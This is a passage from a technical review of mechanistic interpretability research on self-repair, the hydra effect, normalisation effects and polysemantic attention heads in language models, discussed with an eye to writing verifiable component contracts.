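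If dropout isn't responsible, the hydra effect looks like a waste of parameters, because a model in use never loses a whole attention layer. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the benefit might come during training. A gradient descent update might occasionally break a working component, and a network with a backup would lose less performance, so training could favour backups even without dropout. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is conjecture. They did not measure how often updates break components, or track when in training the hydra effect appears.

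The conjecture only needs to explain takeover, the one puzzling part of the compensation. An erasing MLP layer suppresses the model's top-ranked token on every ordinary run, and its response to an ablation could be a by-product of that. Erasure accounts for nearly all of the compensation at layer 23, where compensation is most regular.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, suggest why models might learn to suppress an answer. They tested Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data, on the indirect object task. In the smaller models, the right name's lead over the wrong one rose above its final value partway through the network and then fell. In four of the models, which they followed through training, the strength of suppression broadly tracked the size of this overshoot. That fits the idea that suppression develops as a correction,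 but they did not test this by intervening on either one.

Takeover also has a rival explanation. Under the iterative inference hypothesis, many heads can do the same job, and each does it only if the residual stream indicates that it still needs doing. The earliest capable head normally does it. If that head is removed, the next one detects that the job is unfinished and does it instead. Takeover could therefore occur even if no components were ever disabled during training. The hypothesis probably doesn't cover every head, since Rushing and Nanda report, though only anecdotally, that induction heads and previous token heads don't seem to have replacements. The best test would be to find out what the compensating heads detect in the residual stream, which McGrath and colleagues leave open.

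### Compensation at other sizes

The 70% figure comes from one model and one kind of prompt, and Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that it does not carry over to other settings. They zeroed heads that copy the right name in six Pythia models and compared the models at the point where the ablation removed 0.5 logits of direct effect. The 410-million-parameter model recovered about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about 0.12.

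On a separate set of prompts, the 6.9-billion-parameter model recovered roughly a third of a loss of about 0.8 logits. It is the closest in size to Chinchilla 7B, which recovered about 70%. The experiments differ too much for these results to contradict each other. Gupta and colleagues removed selected heads rather than whole layers, inserted zeros rather than patches, and tested names rather than facts. But the 70% figure evidently does not hold for all models of around 7 billion parameters.

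The number of heads that respond also changed with model size. Gupta and colleagues selected the smallest set of heads that covered 90% of the positive response, excluding heads that suppress copied names. This set contained one head in the 1-billion-parameter model and 34 in the 12-billion-parameter model. In the larger model, the attention heads' net response was only 0.07 logits, but holding the selected heads at their normal outputs increased the damage by about 0.30. Some of this gap comes from the selected heads' influence on later components. Gupta and colleagues suspect that heads responding in opposite directions account for more of it, but they haven't tested this.

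McGrath and colleagues measured whole attention layers in Chinchilla 7B, not individual heads. A layer's total contribution could therefore stay the same even if its heads changed a good deal, because those changes could cancel out.

Gupta and colleagues also tested the effect of storing weights at lower precision, which companies often do to save memory and which degrades components without removing them. When they reduced ten heads of the 410-million-parameter model to 4-bit weights, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the answer's lead fell by only 0.54. They deliberately rounded the weights badly, so these losses are not typical. Still, the rest of the network compensated for heads that were damaged but running, so self-repair doesn't require removing a component.

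### Reading importance from one ablation

Suppose layer A contributes 1 logit and later layers make up 70% of its loss, while layer B contributes 0.4 logits and nothing compensates for it. Ablating A lowers the logit by 0.3 and ablating B lowers it by 0.4, so B ranks first by total effect. A ranks first by direct effect, but this measure ignores that later MLP layers may erase part of what A writes even in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues see problems with both measures. They warn in particular against automated methods that choose which components to remove by their total effect, though they add that such methods still give some signal because compensation is usually incomplete.

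*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) places the hydra effect in a class that philosophers of causation call preemption. Two causes are each sufficient for an effect, and one of them acts first, which leaves the other with nothing to do. The usual test for a cause is whether the effect would have happened without it. Here the effect would have happened without either one, so the test misses both. (This applies to takeover. Under pure erasure, the upstream component had no net effect for anything to preempt.)

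*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a score cannot always distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component if it depends only on the component's activation, its derivative and the effect of ablating it alone, all measured in the intact model. The proof constructs a case in which the two components match on all three, so every such score must rate them equally. The paper's method instead ablates each candidate with the main component in place and again with it removed, then ranks candidates by how much the effect grows.

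On the name movers of GPT-2 Small, this ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best score from the intact model did so 67% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the backup heads are evidently not quite dormant in the intact model, which fits with several of them already behaving like name movers before the knockout.

However, Gong and colleagues have to know the main components in advance. Wang and colleagues exposed the backup heads by removing three heads together, and GPT-2 Small has 487,344 possible sets of three. Without some idea of where to look, researchers would soon have to test combinations exhaustively, which contracts are supposed to avoid.

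The hydra effect undermines the use of single ablations to decide which components deserve a specification, or to conclude that a component does nothing because ablating it has little effect. It doesn't show that a component can't have a fixed specification, since a specification doesn't have to say how important the component is.

### Loose coupling

The same experiment is also encouraging for local reasoning, because ablating one layer noticeably affected only a few others. McGrath and colleagues therefore describe the model's layers as "relatively loosely coupled". If only layer 20 and some MLP layers respond to the loss of layer 18, only their contracts need an assumption about what layer 18 writes. An engineer could reason about the other attention layers as though layer 18 were still working.

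The evidence that one attention layer responds while the rest do not is weaker than the evidence for compensation. It comes from worked examples that McGrath and colleagues call largely anecdotal. Their results for the full set of prompts are mostly totals over the downstream layers, which don't show how many layers responded.

Direct effect also measures a layer's output only in the direction that points towards the answer, so a layer could change everything else it writes and still appear unaffected. McGrath and colleagues raise the possibility that layer 20 replaces other information that layer 18 would have supplied, as well as its push on the logit. In that case, the layers after 20 would look independent of layer 18 only because layer 20 had repaired their input.

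Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the whole output instead. They skipped one layer at a time in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and calculated how far each later layer's output vector moved relative to its original length. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect on the layers after it, even though layers in that half were as important for the prediction as early ones. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later layers much more.

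They recorded the largest change at any token in any prompt. The small changes in the second half are therefore quite convincing, but the large ones in the first half could come from a handful of tokens. McGrath and colleagues saw most compensation in layers 18 to 23 of the Chinchilla model, which are in its second half, so the two studies agree about that region. A small movement of the whole vector can include a sizeable change along the one direction that affects the answer. "Loosely coupled" is probably the wrong description of the first half. It also fits poorly with McGrath and colleagues' own early layers, which affect the answer almost entirely through other components.

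Even in the second half, a verifier would need an upper limit on how far each layer can respond and a lower limit on any compensation that the proof relies on, and a best-fitting line gives neither. At layer 23, the line leaves 8% of the variance unexplained, so the compensation on a given prompt typically differs from the line by about 28% of its standard deviation (the square root of 0.08), and on some prompts by more. Csordás and colleagues' maximum is closer to what a contract requires, but it covers only ten maths problems, and a guarantee has to cover every input that satisfies the assumption.

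## Self-repair of single attention heads on ordinary text

The Chinchilla experiments removed whole attention layers on factual prompts, and both choices could have made the compensation look messier than it is. Removing a whole layer may disturb the rest of the network in ways that removing one head would not. Rushing and Nanda expected smaller ablations to give cleaner results. They ablated one head at a time, on ordinary text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. Self-repair appeared in all three families, but the results were no cleaner.

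### One head, a million tokens

Rushing and Nanda ran the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million tokens from The Pile, its training dataset. For every head and every token, they recorded the head's direct effect on the logit of the actual next token. They then resample-ablated the head and recorded the new logit. For many heads, the logit fell on average by less than the direct effect.

Averages over all tokens are not very informative, because a head has a sizeable direct effect on only a small share of them. On the rest, the ratio of self-repair to direct effect can be absurd. If a head contributes 0.01 logits and the logit happens to rise by 0.05 after the ablation, self-repair comes out at 600% of the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda therefore ranked the tokens by each head's direct effect and kept the top 2%, or 20,000 out of a million. On these tokens, many heads in later layers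 showed self-repair. The results cover only the tokens where each head helps most, and exclude those where its direct effect lowers the correct token's logit.

Rushing and Nanda call self-repair *imperfect* because the network usually doesn't fully make up for the loss of a removed head. They call it *noisy* because the amount of repair differs between layers, between heads in the same layer, and between tokens for the same head. To show the variation between tokens, they hand-picked four heads of Pythia-410M and plotted 5,000 tokens for each. For heads 22.11 and 20.6, the network made up part of the loss on average, but individual tokens scattered widely around that average. For heads 23.1 and 20.14, the size of the direct effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit. This is more surprising for head 20.14, which has large direct effects.

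On some tokens the network overcorrects. If a head contributes 0.5 logits and removing it raises the logit by 0.1, self-repair is 0.6 logits.

Rushing and Nanda conclude that no rule such as "late heads recover 70%" fits the data and that self-repair is unlikely to have a single mechanism. Some of the noise may come from the random replacement text, which disturbs some tokens far more than others.

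### Normalisation as a repair mechanism

In Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer run in parallel, so no other attention head or MLP comes after a head in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair for these heads, which only the final normalisation could have produced.

Write S for its divisor (the earlier σ) in the ordinary run and S′ for the divisor after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda measure direct effects with the original divisor. If only the head's output changes, then

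new logit = (S/S′) × (logit + ΔDE)

Subtracting the old logit gives their formula:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

The first term rescales the logit that was already there. The second is the loss of the head's own contribution, also rescaled. Subtracting ΔDE from both sides leaves the self-repair:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE)

Normalisation therefore adds a percentage of whatever logit remains, however much or little the head had contributed. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the ablation brings that to zero, so that 9.5 remains before rescaling:

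| S/S′ | New logit | Change in logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 9.31 | −0.69 | −0.19 |
| 1.00 | 9.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1.02 | 9.69 | −0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1.06 | 10.07 | +0.07 | 0.57 |

A 2% change in the divisor offsets more than a third of the loss, and a 6% change overcorrects even though no component has responded. The amount offset also depends on the original logit. With a logit of 3, a ratio of 1.02 would offset only 0.05 of the same loss. Some of the variation between tokens may therefore have nothing to do with the head or with the components that read its output.

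The rescaling applies to every token in the vocabulary, so it makes the model more confident in the token it already ranks first. If the right token trails the top-ranked one by 2 logits, a ratio of 1.02 widens the gap to 2.04. The measure can then show repair even though the rescaling has made the right token less likely relative to the top-ranked one.

Self-repair requires S′ to be smaller than S. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this happens because, on tokens where one head strongly supports the right answer, other components probably support it too, so their outputs point in similar directions. Removing one shortens the residual stream, and an unrelated replacement is unlikely to lengthen it again. They tested this on head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, chosen because it shows the effect well. On its top 2% of tokens, S/S′ exceeded 1 in 90.66% of cases with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation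 and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

To estimate how much normalisation contributes to self-repair, Rushing and Nanda divided its effect on each token by the head's direct effect, capped the result at 0% and 100%, and averaged. In most models, the average was around 30% in many layers. They treat this as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise figure, because the uncapped ratios can be extreme. The caps also make the average ambiguous, since normalisation could be compensating for 30% of the direct effect on every token, or for all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the others. The cap at 0% also raises the average, because it counts tokens on which normalisation made the loss worse as zero.

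Elsewhere, the paper gives the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is different from a share of the head's direct effect. If the network restores 60% of a head's direct effect, and normalisation alone restores 30%, then normalisation accounts for half of the self-repair.

Gupta and colleagues found that normalisation contributed less to self-repair. When they removed about 0.8 logits of direct effect from each of six Pythia models, normalisation restored between 1% and 15% of it. Part of the difference probably comes from their score, which was the right name's lead over the wrong one. This lead averaged 4 to 5 logits, and normalisation adds less to a small score than to a large one.

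Ahmad and colleagues attribute even less of the response to normalisation, at most 4.5% in the three components they checked. But they replaced an upstream component's value with its value on a prompt with the opposite answer, which need not reduce the norm of the residual stream. They accept that normalisation is a cause of self-repair when an experimenter deletes a component.

### Erasure neurons

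The rest of the self-repair comes from later heads and MLP layers. In the Chinchilla model, late MLP layers erased part of what the attention layers wrote. To find the neurons responsible for self-repair, Rushing and Nanda ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M and examined the 2% of tokens on which the final MLP layer compensated most for the ablation. On each of these tokens, they identified the neuron that compensated most. This neuron had usually lowered the logit of the correct next token, and it lowered it less after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda call this response *anti-erasure*.

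The layer as a whole usually supported the right token, so measuring only the whole layer would have missed the erasure inside it. However, choosing the neuron with the largest rise favours neurons that started low, so the selection may produce some of this pattern.

On any one token, a few neurons do much of an MLP layer's self-repair. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, yet on more than 40% of the tokens tested, the top neuron alone compensated for at least 10% of head 30.8's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda report, without giving figures, that a few top neurons often account for nearly all of the layer's self-repair.

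Other neurons also change. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 60% of the neurons barely change, while the other 40% make small changes that largely cancel out. In Pythia-410M, the thousand neurons that repaired the most accounted for only about half of the total change in the layer, counting both increases and decreases. Not all the top repairers are erasure neurons. In Llama-7B, only the top one had a negative direct effect on average.

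The few neurons that repair the most also change from token to token. Rushing and Nanda took the tokens where head 10.11 showed the most self-repair and listed the ten neurons that repaired the most on each. No neuron was in the top ten on more than 16% of these tokens. The same neurons often recurred within one prompt, which would make sense if each neuron suppressed a particular group of related tokens. The 16% figure comes from one head in one small model, so repair of other heads may rely more consistently on the same neurons.

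A single erasure neuron is easy to specify because its function is a short formula, but the compensation is much harder to specify. To guarantee that the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M compensates for some share of a head's lost effect, an engineer would need to bound the combined response of all 3,072 neurons. Specifying the few neurons that contributed most of the compensation on one token would not help with the next token.

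### The iterative inference hypothesis

Erasure and normalisation explain how the effect of removing a head can shrink without another component taking over its function. The iterative inference hypothesis, on which each layer refines a prediction of the next token, is meant to explain cases where another component does take over. Rushing and Nanda suggest that two signals control this takeover. In their account, an early component writes a signal that a function is needed. The first head able to perform the function does so and writes a second signal that it is done, which keeps later heads from repeating it.

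Researchers can read a fairly good prediction from the stream before the last layer. This fits the idea that the model improves its prediction gradually, but it doesn't show that a head's output depends on whether the stream already contains what the head would add. To test for this dependence, Rushing and Nanda added a head's output to the stream that the same head reads and ran the model again. The direct effect of some heads fell, and they call these heads *self-repressing*. For example, when they added the output of head 21.1 of GPT-2 Medium at one, three and five times its normal size, the head's direct effect fell in proportion.

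The proportional fall suggests a graded signal more than a simple mark that the job is done. But the fall may just be a side effect of normalisation. GPT-2 normalises the residual stream before it enters each head, so adding a large vector shrinks everything else in the head's input. Other heads contributed more when they received their own output, and some showed a mixture of the two responses.

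An experiment by Gupta and colleagues counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which a backup head reads the completion signal directly from an earlier head's output. If this version were right, blocking that output from reaching the backup head alone should be enough to activate it. They blocked the output of the heads that copy the right name from reaching selected backup heads, while every other component still received it. The backup heads' contribution stayed about the same or fell slightly, although it had risen when they ablated the copying heads outright. If there is a completion signal, it probably reaches the backup heads through other components.

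The hypothesis also does not seem to cover every head. Besides the previous token and induction heads, which appear to have no replacements, Rushing and Nanda point to the S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 Small, which belong to a circuit with several steps that would be hard to duplicate in later layers. They suggest that a model may have dedicated heads for jobs it needs on every prompt, and that other jobs may take too many resources to duplicate. However, their measure may miss repair of such heads, because it tracks only direct effects and previous token heads work mainly through other heads. They describe this focus as a strong limitation of their work.

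### States that no input produces

Ablating a head replaces its output in an otherwise ordinary run, which may create a combination of activations that no input would produce. The model was not trained on such combinations, so later components may respond to them erratically, and some apparent repair could be accidental.

Rushing and Nanda raise this objection against their own results. They first assumed that models had learned self-repair, but the part due to normalisation turned out to be a side effect of the ablation changing the length of the stream. They reply that normalisation explains only up to about 30% of self-repair on average, but this doesn't show that the rest is free of similar side effects. They think further discoveries of this kind may explain many more cases. In the meantime, they recommend avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation fixed, or changing only what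 particular later components receive.

The objection matters because a contract for a model in normal use doesn't have to cover states that no input produces. If compensation happened only in those states, a verifier could ignore it. But when damage enters through the prompt, the resulting states come from inputs the model might receive.

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained two small transformers without MLP layers on undamaged number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and tested them on sequences with some numbers replaced. A model predicted the next number correctly 95% of the time when 10% of the numbers were set to zero, 67% when 30% were, and 23% when half were. Garg and Beck also tested five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions with deleted, replaced or misspelled words or inserted irrelevant sentences.

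To trace the recovery, Garg and Beck ran a damaged input and, one layer at a time, restored the activations at selected positions to their values from the undamaged run. At the first layer of their ten-layer model, restoring a damaged position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an undamaged one. A few layers later, restoring the undamaged positions had the larger effect, and by the end almost all of the effect came from restoring the final position. The pretrained models showed the same shift, at a depth that varied with the task.

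Garg and Beck also tested whether recovery depends on particular heads by making every head in one layer at a time attend equally to all earlier positions. With 10% zeros, accuracy averaged 95.3% across the ten layers tested, compared with 94.9% when they left the heads alone. If recovery had depended entirely on one layer, the average would have dropped to about 85%. So no single layer's attention patterns are essential, but the other layers may have compensated for the disabled one, which is the usual difficulty in interpreting a single ablation.

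Garg and Beck describe this recovery as related to self-repair but distinct from it. A damaged sequence usually still contains enough numbers to determine the rule, so the model may be working out the answer from what is left, without one component making up for another. They didn't break the logit down into direct effects, which could have distinguished these two explanations. The study shows that models can recover from damage in states that real inputs produce, but not that they do so by the mechanisms Rushing and Nanda found.

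In another experiment, they moved the activation at the final position in steps from its undamaged value to its damaged one, and compared the logit with a linear prediction from its slope at the undamaged value. A quarter of the way along, the prediction was accurate whether or not the model answered correctly. At the damaged value, the prediction errors in the last layer were about six to eight times as large on inputs the model got wrong as on those it got right. A simple linear contract might therefore hold near the undamaged state, but it would be least accurate on the inputs where the model fails.

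A verifier could try to exclude those inputs by checking an assumption while the model runs. Garg and Beck trained a linear classifier to predict failure from the first layer's output on a damaged prompt. Flagging the 10% of inputs with the highest predicted risk caught between 16% and 33% of the failures, depending on the model. That is better than chance, but a contract's assumption would have to exclude every input on which the guarantee fails.

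### Writing a contract from averages

Suppose a head contributes 1 logit on each of ten tokens, and the network restores 0.7 logits on average when the head is removed. The repair could be complete on seven tokens and absent on the other three. A contract that guaranteed at least 0.7 logits of repair would then fail on those three tokens, and the strongest guarantee that held on all ten would be at least zero. Because the network can overcorrect, a proof may also need an upper limit on repair, for instance if the head was suppressing a wrong answer and removing the head is supposed to let the network output that answer.

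Contracts that each hold on only 95% of tokens are hard to combine, because their exceptions may fall on different tokens. Twenty contracts that each fail on 5% of tokens may leave no token on which all twenty hold. The 95% figure would also apply only to text like the sample used to measure it.

Rushing and Nanda restricted their measurements to the tokens where a head matters most, selected by the head's direct effect on the word that actually came next. Restricting the contract in the same way creates a further problem, because a component can't read that word from the residual stream and so the restriction can't be an assumption about the component's input. Using the model's own top-ranked token instead avoids this, but then the contract no longer concerns the right answer.

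The ablation gives the same result every time for the same input and replacement. The results look noisy because an average leaves out the variables that determine them. For normalisation, those variables are known. A proof that S/S′ always stays between 0.98 and 1.02 would limit the effect of normalisation to 2% of the remaining logit on every token, or 0.19 logits in the example above. But this proof would need limits on the length of the final residual stream, and every component in the model contributes to that length.

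## Attention heads that do different work in different contexts

A head's role can change with the input text, even when researchers haven't removed any part of the model. For instance, one head in Pythia-1.4B helps to continue numbered lists and also helps to complete acronyms. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small changed role because researchers had removed other heads, so one could object that the ablation created states no input would produce. That objection doesn't apply when a head's role changes on ordinary text, so a contract for normal use has to cover everything the head does on such text.

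### Successor heads

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found heads that turn an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They found these heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

Their test for successor heads uses only the model's weights. They run a token through the embedding and the first MLP layer, then through the head as if it attended only to that token, and convert the result into logits. The head passes for that token if the next item in the series gets a higher logit than any other item in the series. A head counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens in eight series, which include the numbers up to 200, the days, the months and the letters of the alphabet.

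This establishes what the head writes when it attends to "Monday", but not what else it does. To find out, Gould and colleagues took the strongest successor head of Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0, and ran the model on 128 random passages from The Pile. At each position they replaced the head's direct effect with its average and checked whether the prediction of the next token got worse. They sorted the positions where the head had helped into four behaviours:

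| Behaviour | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | the next token is the successor of one of the five tokens the head attends to most | "14- and" → "15" |
| Acronyms | the next token is an acronym whose last letter begins the word the head attends to most | "Microsoft Test Manager (" → "MT" |
| Copying | the next token has already occurred and is one of the five the head attends to most | – |
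| Greater-than | the next token comes later in a series than one of those five, and succession does not apply | "first" → "third" |

Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's reduction in loss, and acronyms, copying and greater-than together accounted for about a third. The remaining 28.7% fell outside these four behaviours. Copying was negligible at positions where head 12.0 contributed more than any other head.

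These conditions depend on where the head attended and which token came next, not on what the head wrote, so a position can count as succession even if the head helped in some other way. The weights also suggest that succession and greater-than are one behaviour. Given an item such as "third", the head boosts the successor and also boosts later items more than earlier ones. This single rule would look like succession when the next item is correct and like greater-than when a later one is.

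Acronyms don't fit that rule. Gould and colleagues considered the combination of succession and acronyms the cleanest example yet of a *polysemantic* component in a large language model, meaning one that does several distinct things. They also note that the two can compete, since the text after "the First Limited Corporation" might continue with "Second" or with "FLC".

### How common such heads are

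The behaviour of one head in a four-layer transformer without MLP layers also varies with context. On code, it sometimes attends to the last few tokens and sometimes acts as an induction head. At the start of an indented line, it may instead attend to an earlier line with deeper indentation. Forcing the head to attend only to the start of the text worsens the model's predictions in all three situations, so all three behaviours help the model predict. The current token doesn't determine which behaviour appears. An automatic classification also left many of the head's attention patterns unlabelled, including consistent behaviours that didn't fit any of its categories.

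*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) estimates how many of GPT-2 Small's attention heads do different work in different contexts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a layer's output as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as text about pets.

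Kissane and colleagues trained one autoencoder per attention layer, on the outputs of its 12 heads joined end to end. Each feature therefore splits into 12 slices, one for each head, and the length of a slice indicates how much of the feature that head writes:

share of head k = |slice k| / (|slice 1| + … + |slice 12|)

For each of the model's 144 heads, they took the ten features with the largest share and read examples of text that activated them. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The other 130 heads, or 90%, appeared to do at least two different things.

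They checked one of the 130 heads, head 10.2, without using autoencoders. Its features had suggested that it copies digits (as in "Image 2/8", then "Image 5/8") and completes web addresses after "pic.twitter.com/". The researchers wrote artificial prompts for both tasks and ablated each head of layer 10 in turn. Ablating head 10.2 had the largest effect on the loss for both tasks. Head 10.2 is also one of the two backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found to copy both names in the sentence. Copying digits and copying names could be the same job, but completing web addresses seems different, because the characters after "pic.twitter.com/" usually aren't copied from anything.

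Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that ten related features don't prove a head does only one thing, since an unrelated eleventh may exist. They may also have missed some single-task heads, because ten features might not reveal a common pattern or because an autoencoder had learned a misleading feature. When they sampled 30 features from each layer, between 60% and 97% made sense to a human reader. They summarize the result as "at least 90%", but the errors could go in either direction, so the figure is an estimate rather than a minimum.

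Whether a head does different work in different contexts also depends on what counts as one task. A head that copies digits, names and quoted phrases does three tasks if each kind of copying counts separately, but only one if all copying counts as the same task.

### Several rules or one

Strictly speaking, every head computes one function, so the dispute is over whether that function is best described as several unrelated rules that share one set of weights or as one general rule that looks different in each context. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a likely example of each in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

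One early head follows several rules. Earlier work had linked it to measuring line width, and it attends from a line break back to the previous one. On a broad sample of text, it also connects the parts of words that the model splits into several tokens (from "ability" back to "interpret") and the parts of years (from "776" back to "1" in 1776). Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where it wrote most strongly, and looked for the directions in which these vectors varied most. In all three sets, the behaviours formed separate clusters.

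The clusters make it fairly likely that the head treats the three situations differently, but they don't prove it, because the differences between them could lie in directions that don't affect the head's attention. Luger and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by building three heads that each perform one behaviour and checking whether together they reproduce the original.

One head that may follow a single general rule was previously known for answering multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct option and copies its label. But none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions, and its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud. When it helped to classify the sentiment of a text or continue a dialogue, it also attended to content that earlier components had marked as relevant and copied it.

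These cases involve different features. The feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question is never active at the same time as the one for a sentiment label. Features for various kinds of relevant content are almost perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close to one another. Luger and colleagues made the same comparison for the line-width head's handling of years and found that the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

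That is better evidence than a similarity between examples, because it concerns the head's map itself. Luger and colleagues still call the single rule only their best guess. They examined a handful of texts and don't have a description of the head precise enough to test on other texts.

Gould and colleagues tested how general the succession rule is. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found features that tokens with the same last digit tend to share. One is active for "2", "32", "second" and "February". A linear classifier they trained to read the last digit of numbers was also right for 94 of 102 tokens from the other seven series. They then edited tokens, for example by replacing the "five" feature in "fifth" with the "seven" feature, and checked whether the head now produced "eighth".

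For edits to a higher digit, this worked in 89% of cases with the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% with the months. It did not work with days or letters. The features also lack the head's bias toward later items, so the head must use some other information about order. "Add one to the position in the series" is therefore a good summary of the head's behavior on ordered items, but it omits part of the mechanism.

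### What token statistics predict

A head can follow a single rule even if its output varies from text to text. For example, an induction head attends to whatever token followed an earlier copy of the current token, so its output depends heavily on the text.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured this kind of dependence. They predicted each head's output from the tokens a text contains, ignoring their order. From a sample of web text, they calculated W(s,t), the average attention that a head pays from token s to token t when both are present, and μ(t), the average vector that it carries over from t. For a new text, the prediction is

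Â(s,t) = W(s,t) / Σ W(s,t′)

predicted output = Σ Â(s,t) × μ(t)

where both sums run over the tokens in the text. The deviation is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the actual and the predicted output, so it is zero if they point the same way. To rank the heads of GPT-2 Small, Adler and colleagues averaged both outputs over many texts for each current token before they compared them.

The duplicate token heads 0.1, 0.10 and 3.0 had deviations close to zero. They attend to copies of the current token, and averages over pairs of tokens capture that well. Three induction heads were among the twenty heads with the largest deviations, and so were several name movers:

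| Head | Role | Deviation | Due to attention | Due to content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | moves positions | 0.412 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.288 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 9.9 | name mover | 0.262 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 6.9 | induction | 0.257 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 10.0 | name mover | 0.248 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The last two columns split each deviation by source. A head may attend to different tokens than the averages predict, or the tokens it attends to may carry content specific to this text. Induction heads deviate mainly for the first reason, and name movers mainly for the second.

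A head with a large deviation may still be easy to specify. The head with the largest deviation moves information about a token's position in the text, and the prediction doesn't include positions. A contract that included positions might describe this head quite simply.

A small deviation also doesn't mean that token statistics could serve as a contract, because the deviation is an average over many texts and a contract has to hold in each one. Heads 1.0, 2.3 and 2.5 always attend to the previous token. In any single text, such a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, while the prediction spreads attention over many. Their deviations are small only because these errors cancel out in the average.

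Adler and colleagues noticed that heads at opposite ends of the ranking often work together. Previous token heads, which have small deviations, provide input to induction heads, which have large ones. Duplicate token heads and name movers are related in the same way. They hypothesize that retrieving something from a text takes two stages. One head applies the same simple rule at every position and stores the results, and a later head retrieves the relevant one.

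This division would suit contracts, because the writing head's guarantee would hold at every position and could serve as the reading head's assumption. The proof would still have to show that nothing between the two heads erases what the first one wrote.

### Reuse across tasks and changes over training

Some heads contribute to many tasks that researchers have studied separately. Head 9.9 in GPT-2 Small is documented as both a "name mover" and a "letter mover", and it may be applying the same copying rule to different material.

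Adler and colleagues found a more striking case in head 14.0 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They gave the model short lists of examples, such as "hot: cold", to show it what kind of answer to give. They recorded each head's average output on these prompts, inserted it into prompts where the answers didn't match the task, and measured how far the right answer recovered. Head 14.0 ranked first on all six tasks: antonyms, capital cities, past tenses, languages, currencies and translation into French.

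Head 14.0's output probably differs between these tasks. When Adler and colleagues summed the outputs of the ten highest-ranked heads and added the result to a prompt without examples, the model named the right capital city 91% of the time, but the same method never produced a correct French translation. Head 14.0 may encode which task the examples show, which would fit all six tasks, but nobody has demonstrated this.

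The amount of reuse also depends on how researchers select heads. When Adler and colleagues ranked heads by how much their outputs on a task differed from the corpus average, only two or three of the top ten were the same. The new selection came from earlier layers and varied more from task to task.

A head's importance for a task also changes during training. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how Pythia models learn to interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how well the distance between the model's vectors for the two uses predicted human judgements of how related the meanings are. The smallest model, Pythia-14M, was close to its final performance by step 2,000, about 1.4% of the way through training. In heads 3.1 and 3.2, attention from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning changed along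 with the model's performance over training.

Ablating the identified heads made the models worse at telling the meanings apart, especially Pythia-14M. The two heads identified in Pythia-14M are in the same layer, so neither can respond to the removal of the other. They may still supply overlapping information, in which case removing one at a time would understate what the pair contributes. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, make the general point that if the effect of removing one component depends on whether another is present, importance isn't a property of either component alone.

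"Resolves ambiguity" also overstates what these two heads do. In the original sentences, the word that determined the meaning always came directly before the ambiguous one. When Rivière and Trott inserted "kind of" between them, or used a verb to determine the meaning, the heads of Pythia-14M were much less reliable. Some heads in the 410-million-parameter model kept attending to the right word. The smaller model is also poor at the task. Its distances explain only 15% of the variance in the human judgements, compared with 52% for the larger model.

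Adler and colleagues measured the importance of context-specific attention as a whole. At 19 points in the training of three Pythia models, they replaced the heads' outputs for the 1,000 most frequent tokens with predictions from token statistics. For roughly the first hundred steps, the replacement barely changed the loss, although the models were already learning fast. The difference in loss then grew sharply around the time induction heads form.

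After that, the average deviation of the heads levelled off or fell, but replacing them did increasing damage because the models had come to depend more on their outputs. A head's importance and its behaviour can therefore change separately during training. A contract has to match the weights, so it needs checking again after further training.

### A list of cases or a broader rule

If a head packs several rules into one set of weights, its specification is a list of cases, like the modes of the two-button stopwatch, except that conditions on the residual stream determine which case applies. Heads suit this better than neurons, which always write along the same direction. A head can write the results of different rules along different directions, so later components may be able to distinguish them.

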